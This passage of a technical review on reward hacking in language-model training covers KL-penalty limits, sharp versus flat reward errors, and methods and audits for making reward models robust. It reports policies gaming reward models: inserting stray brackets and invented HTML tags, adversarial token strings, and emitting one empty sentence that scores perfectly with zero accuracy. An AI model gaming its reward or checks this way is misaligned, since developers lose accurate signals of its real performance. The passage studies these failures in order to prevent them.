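The bound can fail badly for language models because their tokens aren't drawn independently. Suppose the reference model writes one of two 400-token responses, each half the time, and the two have no tokens in common. With L = 0.05, their scores can differ by 20 points. A policy that always writes the higher-scoring one then gains 10 points over the reference average, with a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. At that divergence, the bound allows a gain of at most 0.59 points.

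Versions of the inequality for dependent sequences include a measure of the dependence. In *Transportation cost-information inequalities and applications to random dynamical systems and diffusions*, the bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ adds up the influence of earlier items on the next one. With ρ = 0.9, the 2.24 points become 22.4, more than the 20 points that the edit constraint alone allows. *Concentration of measure without independence* (2016) uses a matrix of each position's influence on every other, and gives the ordinary result when the positions don't influence each other. The textbook *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) includes results by Marton for vectors, which also weaken as the dependence grows. In a language model, starting with "No" instead of "Yes" can change almost everything that follows, so ρ could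 well be too large for these bounds to help.

Developers can avoid the problem by measuring the gain directly. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy gives log(π/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. Averaging this under π gives KL(π ‖ π_ref), and averaging it under π_ref gives −KL(π_ref ‖ π). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = β · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)],

which is exact and needs no assumption about tokens or tails. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also rewrote the gain so that anyone can estimate it before training. The developer samples responses from the reference model, weights each by e^(r/β), and subtracts the plain average score from the weighted one. About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β need more.

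If the developer also has true rewards for the samples, the same weights predict the change in true reward. This matters because a small gain in average score can hide a large change in behaviour. The ten-edit trick in the first table goes from appearing in 0.1% of responses to 13%, but adds only 0.064 points to the average score.

These formulas give the limits for ideal training. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on summarization and safety, picking the best of N came close to the limit, but three common training algorithms, including GRPO, raised the score much less for the same KL divergence. Real training may therefore exploit slack less efficiently than the formulas allow.

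The KL penalty gives much less protection if very high scores are not rare enough. Kwa and colleagues studied heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. They proved that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward. Suppose the reference model's responses score v or more with probability 1/v². A policy can gain about 10 points by writing such responses with probability 10/v. For v = 1,000,000, this raises their probability from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, at a KL divergence of about 0.00016. Almost all of the policy's responses are the same as before, and the gain comes from a tiny fraction with extremely high scores.

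Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this in practice. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama model looked roughly normal, though its scores for random token sequences were harder to classify. They also point out that scores on finitely many inputs are bounded, so they can only resemble a heavy-tailed distribution. An edit-distance constraint makes the bound explicit. With L = 0.05 and at most 400 tokens, no two scores differ by more than 20. This rules out gains from scores in the millions, but still allows the easy 10-point gain from choosing between two responses.

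### Sharp peaks

Some hacks may work only on narrow peaks, where a slightly different response would score much lower. Ackermann and colleagues tried to keep the policy away from such peaks by regularizing the policy's gradient, without changing the reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues start with a policy whose objective is flat, meaning that small changes to its parameters barely lower the average score. Under some assumptions, such a policy rarely produces two close responses with very different scores. If the true reward is Lipschitz, such pairs are evidence of error in the reward model, and the paper proves how much error they imply.

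Call a pair of responses sharp if they are at most δ apart and their scores differ by more than K. Let P be the probability that two samples from the policy form a sharp pair, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the true reward, not of the reward model. If K > Lδ, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

If K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, people prefer either response in a sharp pair at most 62% of the time, but the reward model predicts more than 88% for one of them, so its prediction is off by at least 0.258. Predicting q when the true frequency is p adds at least 2(p − q)² to the loss, which is 0.133 for each sharp pair. Averaged over all pairs, the extra loss is at least 0.013. For comparison, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has a loss of 0.693.

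Sharp pairs prove that the reward model is wrong, but a model without them can still be wrong. The reversed reward −r*, for example, has no sharp pairs either.

The argument also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, as in robot control, and a distance between responses. Ackermann and colleagues admit that this distance is "difficult to define for LMs". They suggest using the hidden states of the language model being trained, but these change during training. They also concede that the true reward in reasoning tasks may not be continuous, because it may be positive only for one answer in one format.

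The method doesn't need a distance between texts. At each step, it computes the policy gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the parameters to make the gradient smaller, and the update includes a small step in that direction. In one set-up, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

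Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a KL penalty and with reference resets, which keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later judged the policy's answers against reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the reward came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that graded each solution. The figures show win rates for AlpacaFarm and true accuracy for GSM8K at each policy size.

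| Regularization | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | not run | not run |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

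Gradient regularization did best in every column. Without any regularization, the figure collapsed from 37.5% to 1.9%. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies get undeserved scores from the judge by adding excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient's norm grew as the hacking began.

Other measurements support the link between flatness and accuracy. During training of a summarization model with resets, the gradient, the sharpness of the objective and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell together. Strong gradient regularization brought that loss below its starting value, so the reward model was more accurate on the trained policy's responses than on the original ones. Neither a KL penalty nor resets did this in these experiments.

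The effect of resets is harder to explain through the KL penalty alone. In theory, the best policy after i resets with weight β is the same as with a single, weaker penalty of weight β/i, so resets should allow more hacking. Yet they raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summarization model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched that. This suggests that the result depends on which policy training reaches, as well as on how far the penalty lets the policy move from its starting point.

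These experiments make it plausible that many hacks are on sharp peaks. They don't show that a Lipschitz reward model would have prevented those hacks, because they measured flatness in the policy's parameters, and none of the reward models had a smoothness constraint.

### Wide plateaus

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour regions that are flat but wrong, though they say they know of no reward with that problem. The step-by-step reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested seem to have this problem.

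Rephrasing benchmark solutions lowered these models' average scores only slightly, by 0.01 for Qwen and 0.02 for Skywork on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models have 7 billion parameters. Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small policy against a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork, using problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The policy's score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its share of correct answers never exceeded 3% to 4%.

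They next had the trained policy solve problems from the following year's competition, and rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 points gained, or 43%. This result isn't directly comparable with the benchmark, because the smaller Skywork model may be more sensitive to wording than the 7-billion-parameter one. But training also selects wordings that the reward model overrates, and these can be too rare in benchmark text to affect an average. A paraphrase test on ordinary responses can therefore miss most of the score differences between paraphrases that a policy will exploit.

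Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to the solutions' content, since it remained after rephrasing, but that content was nearly always wrong. Even if the reward model had scored these solutions exactly like their paraphrases, the trained policy would still have scored almost twice as high as the original policy while getting hardly any answers right.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. Against the small Skywork model, a string of 100 tokens raised the average for eight solutions from 0.237 to 0.954. The same string raised the average for eight solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. This second gain, 0.619 for 100 insertions, is about 0.0062 per edit, so even an edit-distance constraint with L = 0.01 would have allowed it. The search was much less effective against the larger Skywork model, where the highest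 average was 0.352, and it failed against Qwen.

When Tiwari and colleagues slightly altered the 100-token string, the score stayed high over a broad region. The volume under this part of the reward surface was 2.2 times the volume around random strings, though some of that difference comes from the region's height rather than its width. Still, limiting the steepness of the reward does little against a hack if similar strings score almost as well.

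Policy training against Qwen produced the clearest case of a region that is flat and wrong. Qwen checks a solution for its first mistake, and the solution's overall score is the lowest score of any step. Within 100 training steps, the policy was outputting only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This scored 1.0 because it contains no mistake, but the policy's accuracy was 0%.

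A smoothness constraint would not reveal this failure. Other empty openings contain no mistakes either, so they would probably score about the same, and the reward model could satisfy a strict constraint on meaning around this one. This empty opening is also hundreds of edits from a full solution, so a constraint based on edit distance would allow their scores to differ widely. The reward model's error is excessive invariance, because it scores an empty reply as highly as a correct proof. Monitoring the gradient would not help either, because once every response in a group is identical, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves zero for all of them and the policy gradient vanishes. Gradient regularization might have steered training elsewhere before the collapse, but nobody has tested it on this reward model.

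### Which hacks smoothness can stop

A Lipschitz constraint can limit an overrated response's score only if some nearby response has the same true reward and an accurate score. The overrated response can then score at most L·d higher, where d is the distance between the two. L·d has to be small compared with β for this limit to discourage the policy from favoring the overrated response.

| Hack | Nearest equally good response with an accurate score | Edit-distance constraint | Constraint on meaning |
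|---|---|---|---|
| Odd characters or a trigger word | The same text without them, a few edits away | Works if L is small | Works if the equivalence covers such changes |
| A favoured style throughout | A plain version, often hundreds of edits away | Too loose | Works if the paraphrases cover the style |
| Repeating the prompt | Another useless reply, probably far away | Too loose | Works only if it treats useless replies as equivalent |
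| Fluent but wrong reasoning | Perhaps none nearby | No help | No help |
| An empty template | Perhaps none nearby | No help | No help |

Brackets and HTML tags that fool a judge belong in the first row, at least when they are few. The 43% of the gain that Tiwari and colleagues removed by rephrasing belongs in the second.

In the last two rows, the reward model overrates the whole neighbourhood, so there is no accurate score for the constraint to spread. For wrong reasoning, the nearest accurately scored text may be a correct solution that differs by one number. The constraint then keeps the wrong solution's score close to the correct one's, so the policy can keep exploiting it. Lowering these scores requires both comparisons that such responses lose and a constraint loose enough for the reward model to learn from them.

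## Combining constraints and auditing the result

A smoothness constraint only pulls scores together. Developers also need training that keeps scores apart where quality differs, and tests that detect both kinds of error. The steps, in order, are:

1. List which changes to a response should leave its score alone, such as rewording a sentence or renaming a variable, and which should move it, such as changing a number or dropping a safety warning.
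2. Build pairs for both lists: tie pairs, whose responses deserve equal scores, and contrast pairs, in which one response is clearly better.
3. Train the reward model to score tie pairs equally and to separate contrast pairs by a required margin.
4. Measure the score gaps on new pairs under every distance, not only the one used in training.
5. Repeat the measurements on fresh samples from the policy after each update of the policy or the reward model.

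### Building and checking the pairs

Contrast pairs are most useful when the two texts are close together, such as a correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit, and tie pairs when they are far apart, such as two correct solutions with different wording. These pairs fall in the two bad cells of the table of close and far pairs, where distance is misleading.

People should check a sample of both kinds. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered mathematical solutions in ways that should not affect their correctness, and three annotators examined 500 of the results. They judged 11.3% of the solutions with reordered steps invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with redundant extra steps and 1.1% of those with added phrases such as "clearly". If a developer checks 100 pairs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

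A program can find some of the wrong labels. Suppose the scores in a tie pair may differ by at most 0.1 and those in a contrast pair must differ by at least 1. If a chain of ties connects two responses, their scores can differ by at most 0.1 per link. If a chain of fewer than ten ties connects the two sides of a contrast pair, the constraints contradict each other, and at least one of the tie or contrast labels involved is wrong. A Lipschitz limit of 0.1 per word edit would likewise contradict a margin of 1 between responses that differ in one word.

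### Losses for ties and margins

For a tie pair with score gap g = r(x,y) − r(x,ỹ), a common loss is

−½ · [log σ(g) + log σ(−g)].

This tie loss is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the two possible winners, and it is smallest at g = 0. Its slope is ½·tanh(g/2), which is 0.05 at a gap of 0.2, 0.23 at a gap of 1, and never more than 0.5. The squared penalty that Wu and colleagues put on paraphrases has a slope that keeps growing with the gap, so false ties do more damage under that penalty. Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, and a tie label on the same pair gets the same weight as those preferences. Under the tie loss, the model's best prediction is 70%, which still ranks the preferred response higher.

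If the model already gives two tied responses equal scores, the slope between them is zero and the tie provides no training signal. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (*Selective Tie Learning*, 2026) therefore train only on the ties with the largest score gaps. They use direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and take β·log(π/π_ref) as the score. For a simple class of policies, and assuming normally distributed differences between the tied responses, they prove that this is the best possible selection from the scores alone. In their experiments, which included large language models, selected ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties.

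However, false ties also tend to have large gaps, because a good model gives the worse response a lower score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate ties are false, and 40 of those are among the 100 with the largest gaps. Selecting these 100 raises the share of false ties from 5% to 40%, so these are the ties people should check.

For a contrast pair in which y is better than y', a developer can require a margin M by adding

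max(0, M − [r(x,y) − r(x,y')])²

to the loss. A margin of 2.9, for example, corresponds to a predicted win rate of 95%. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this one stops pushing once the gap reaches M, so it doesn't add to the endless stretching of scores that Hong and colleagues link to over-optimization. Training that covers several kinds of edit, like the combined method of Tamber and colleagues, still needs a term like this, because its penalties only discourage unwanted score changes.

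### Crome: training on both kinds of pair

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train reward models on both kinds of pair. Their method, Crome, has five steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that determine quality for a prompt, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites responses to improve or damage one attribute while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite and its original form a contrast pair.
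3. Crome attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated prompt. Both responses are now useless, so it labels them a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps those that the model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The final reward model trains on the original comparisons, the contrast pairs and the ties. (The paper's printed formula subtracts the tie loss, which would reward large gaps. It should be added.)

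Step 2 both improves and damages responses, so rewritten text appears among the winners and the losers, and the reward model can't predict the labels just by detecting it. Step 3 needs no paraphraser and no list of irrelevant features. One of the two responses was a better answer to the original prompt, but neither answers the new prompt, so labeling them a tie trains the reward model to ignore their remaining differences, such as length or style.

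However, a model could satisfy all of these ties by giving every irrelevant reply the same low score, and still favour long answers among the relevant ones. Experiments are needed to test whether the training carries over to relevant answers. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses to other prompts.

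| Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety prompts, and it does worse on Chat Hard, where the differences between responses are subtle. Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt 23 of the reWordBench transformations, and a version of Crome that compares two responses directly did better than the baselines on 21 of them. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower on the transformed texts than on the originals, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM, so the gain in robustness was small and much of the improvement was in general accuracy.

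Crome was weakest when trained with contrast pairs alone, and adding any type of tie improved it. Ties from unrelated prompts worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the losing response to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style. Paraphrase ties were not the best on either benchmark, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute partly to paraphrases that accidentally change the content.

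The Crome paper tested the effect on outputs by having each reward model pick the best of N responses. With N = 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28.1% of cases and the ordinary model's in 13.9%, with ties in the rest. With N = 32, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. The larger N produced fewer ties, but Crome's choice won about twice as often as it lost in both cases. This ratio may not hold in policy training, which optimizes much harder against the reward model.

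### Contrast instructions: an earlier test

Concern about reward models missing distinctions goes back at least to *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Its test uses pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. The prompts in each pair have a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9 under a sentence encoder, a range in which prompts are similar but rarely equivalent. For each prompt, the reward model must score the correct answer above the other prompt's answer.

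Reward models with 7 billion parameters succeeded in 53.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and about 83% for people. The same models were right on 75.6% of ordinary test comparisons, so the usual test had not revealed the problem. In a second test, the models had to score an answer higher with its own prompt than with the other prompt, and they succeeded in 49.4% of cases. This result is less informative because the Bradley-Terry loss never compares scores across prompts.

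Shen and colleagues first tried two general remedies. One replaced words in the training responses with synonyms, and the other averaged each score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together they raised the first figure only to 57.3%. Both remedies are forms of smoothing, so they are poorly suited to a test of whether the model misses distinctions.

Training directly on contrasting prompts helped more. In 500 comparisons, human raters preferred the resulting policy's answers 42.2% of the time and those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model 31.1% of the time. The rated usefulness of the answers rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, but their factual accuracy hardly changed (49.1% to 50.0%). Changing "RAM" to "ROM" in the prompt makes a correct answer wrong with one edit. Measuring distance over the prompt and response together would therefore force the scores of the right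 and wrong answers close together, so there is good reason to hold the prompt fixed.

### Discrete rewards: an option without a distance

Developers can also remove small score differences after training, without measuring any distance between texts. Viswanathan and colleagues sort the responses to a prompt into a few groups and give every response in a group the same reward. They judge the result with two measures that are useful in any audit. Score gaps of up to a tolerance ε count as ties.

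- **Discriminative ability** is the probability that the better of two unequal responses scores more than ε above the other.
- **Specificity** is the probability that the scores of two equally good responses differ by at most ε. It is the complement of oversensitivity.

The Skywork reward model scored six correct names and two wrong ones as answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". At a tolerance of 3, its discriminative ability was 83.3%, because it separated ten of the twelve pairs of one correct and one wrong name. Both failures involved Robert Farah, a doubles champion who scored −19.3, below the −18.8 of a player who won nothing that year. The model's specificity was only 25%. Novak Djokovic scored −1.3, 18 points above Farah, although both names are correct.

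Even a reward model that never ranks a worse response above a better one can do badly on specificity. Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1, and the score adds noise spread evenly between −½ and ½. At tolerance ε, discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε), so their average is

½ + ε − ¾ε².

With no tolerance, the average of discriminative ability and specificity is ½, because two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score. The average peaks at 5/6 when ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. Replacing scores below ½ with 0 and scores above ½ with 1 raises both measures to 1.

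In practice nobody knows where the thresholds are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain each score is. They score each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's activations, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and compute the standard deviation σ_i of the results. If two scores differ by m and s = √(σ_i² + σ_j²), the probability that the underlying scores are within Δ of each other is

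Φ((Δ − m)/s) − Φ((−Δ − m)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method forms groups in which this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair, then uses each group's rank as the reward. For Skywork, Δ is 10 and the threshold is 0.8.

If every standard deviation in the Wimbledon example were 2, the probability would be 86% for Djokovic and the women's doubles champion Hsieh Su-wei, who scored −8.2, so they could share a group. It would be 7% for Djokovic and the men's doubles champion Juan Sebastián Cabal, who scored −15.4, so they could not. It would be almost 100% for Farah and the wrong answer just above him. Grouping removes only small errors, and it sometimes merges right answers with wrong ones.

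The same trade-off appears on the part of RewardBench 2 that has several correct answers per prompt. Each cell gives the result for the raw scores, then the result for the groups.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

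The average of the two measures rose for every model. But the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every right answer to score above every wrong one, fell from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM and from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1.

Policy training gave more encouraging results. In one experiment, a fifth of the reward model's training pairs favoured hedging words such as "possibly" and the rest favoured correct answers. A policy trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and became less accurate. Grouping limited the hedging and preserved accuracy. In 24 comparisons across the four public reward models, two KL penalties and three benchmarks, grouping improved the policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 and never made it worse by that much. Training took about 15% longer with grouping.

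The count leaves out some variation in the results. With GRM and the weaker KL penalty, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 39.5% to 45.9%, still below the 47.2% the policy scored before any training. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4%, mainly because one of the three runs failed. The standard deviation was 28 points, so this drop doesn't count as a decline.

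The theory assumes that true reward comes in a few levels. This is plausible for factual questions but not for essays, where grouping would erase real differences. Grouping can also make the reward less smooth, since two responses that differ by a comma may fall into neighbouring groups and get rewards a full level apart. A response's group depends on which other responses are in the batch.

### A worked audit

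Suppose a developer has penalized score changes of more than 0.1 per word edit and wants to know what the reward model learned. The prompt asks when a museum closes on Sundays, and the original response is "The museum closes at 5 pm on Sundays". The scores and embedding distances below are made up. Distances and ratios are listed in the order edits, embedding, meaning. Each ratio is the size of the score change divided by the distance.

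| Change to the response | True change | Score change | Distances | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17:00" for "5 pm" | 0 | −0.02 | 2, 0.10, 0 | 0.01, 0.2, infinite |
| "On Sundays you can visit until 5 pm" | 0 | −0.70 | 8, 0.60, 0 | 0.09, 1.2, infinite |
| 30 words of padding | 0 | +2.40 | 30, 0.40, 0 | 0.08, 6.0, infinite |
| Two stray symbols at the end | 0 | +0.90 | 2, 0.90, 0 | 0.45, 1.0, infinite |
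| "6 pm" for "5 pm" | −1 | −0.05 | 1, 0.05, 1 | 0.05, 1.0, 0.05 |
| "The museum is closed on Sundays" | −1 | −1.30 | 4, 0.50, 1 | 0.33, 2.6, 1.3 |

The first four rows are ties. With a tolerance of 0.1, only the change of time format passes, so specificity is 25%. The last two rows are contrasts. The model clearly lowers the score for the claim that the museum is closed, but barely changes it for the wrong hour, so discriminative ability is 50%.

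The ratios show which distance hid each fault. The padding gains 2.4 points but stays within the limit of 0.1 per edit, because it takes 30 edits. A limit of 2 per unit of embedding distance would have caught it. The stray symbols are the reverse case: they exceed the edit limit, but they also move the embedding so far that the ratio there looks normal. Both limits miss the penalty for rewording, which only the meaning distance reveals. (Meaning ratios are infinite for any tie with a nonzero gap, so this column needs a tolerance on the gap itself.)

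Only the contrast pair exposes the wrong hour, because the fault is a score gap that is too small, and an upper limit on the ratios cannot detect that. The last row exceeds both the edit and the embedding limits even though the model correctly lowers the score, so a high ratio is evidence of a fault only in a tie pair.

With β = 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the padded answer, relative to the original, by e^24, or about 26 billion. It would multiply the odds of the wrong hour by e^−0.5, or 0.61. The padding is the most urgent fault, so the next round of training should include more ties between padded and unpadded answers. To fix the wrong hour, it should also include contrast pairs and a looser limit for edits to numbers.

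### From six pairs to thousands

An audit needs many pairs of each type and a way to summarize the results. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) computes the predicted probability that the better response wins, before and after a change. It divides the average drop by its standard deviation to get an effect size, and estimates how often chance alone would produce a drop as large. It reports that 21 of 26 reward models failed on chat prompts, and that synonyms and translation caused the most trouble.

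They then trained two policies against each of ten of these reward models, one with altered prompts and responses in the training and one without. The larger a reward model's effect size, the worse the policy trained with alterations did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This suggests that the audit predicts how much such alterations harm a policy. But the ten were five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out the middle tends to exaggerate a correlation.

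Dividing by the standard deviation also hides rare failures. If a change has no effect on 99 pairs and cuts the probability by 0.9 on one, the average drop is 0.009 and the standard deviation is about 0.09. The effect size is then 0.1, which is not statistically significant with 100 pairs. Training would push a policy toward that one failure. An audit should therefore report the largest gaps and the 99th percentile for each type of change, and somebody should read the worst examples.

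Several patterns deserve attention even if the averages look good:

- The average ratio is low, but a few tie pairs have extreme ratios.
- Ratios are low under the distance used in training and high under the others.
- Gaps on tie pairs and contrast pairs shrink together. The model may only have compressed its scores. Dividing the typical tie gap by the typical contrast gap cancels the scale.
- A change raises the scores of both the better and the worse response, which ranking accuracy doesn't register.
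- The policy's scores fall when someone rephrases its outputs, as in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, while ordinary responses keep theirs.
- Scores become less correlated with correctness after a harmless change. When Shihab and colleagues reordered solution steps, the correlation for the Math-Shepherd reward model fell by 0.15 from a starting value of 0.38, and about a third of the solutions gained more than 10% in score.

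### Testing again during training

An audit covers one reward model on one set of responses, and training changes both. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can score a trained policy's outputs very differently. A reward model that passed the audit before training may therefore fail on the policy's later outputs.

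The reward model's weaknesses also change as it learns. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the score gap between two responses changes when simple rules alter the preferred response's formatting, length or tone, and gives less weight in training to comparisons whose gap changes a lot. With a 4-billion-parameter model, whether the method helped depended on when this change was measured.

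| When they measured sensitivity | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 67.7% |
| Throughout training | 73.1% |

Using outdated measurements gave worse results than using none. Liu and colleagues explain that an untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts that matter, so early measurements reduce the weight of the wrong comparisons.

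Some methods update the policy and the reward model together. *Cooper* (2025) does this for reasoning tasks, using rule-based checks that are reliable when they mark an answer as correct, and reports less reward hacking. With such methods, a developer should keep two sets of audit pairs and train on neither. One set stays fixed. The developer builds the other anew for each audit by editing and rephrasing the current policy's responses, preferably with a different paraphraser from the one used in training.

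Comparing the two sets helps locate a problem. If tie gaps grow on both, the last update probably made the reward model more erratic. If they grow only on the fresh set, the policy has probably found responses that the reward model overrates, and those responses should supply the next tie and contrast pairs. Any hidden-state distances in the audit should come from a frozen copy of the network, so that the ratios stay comparable across updates.
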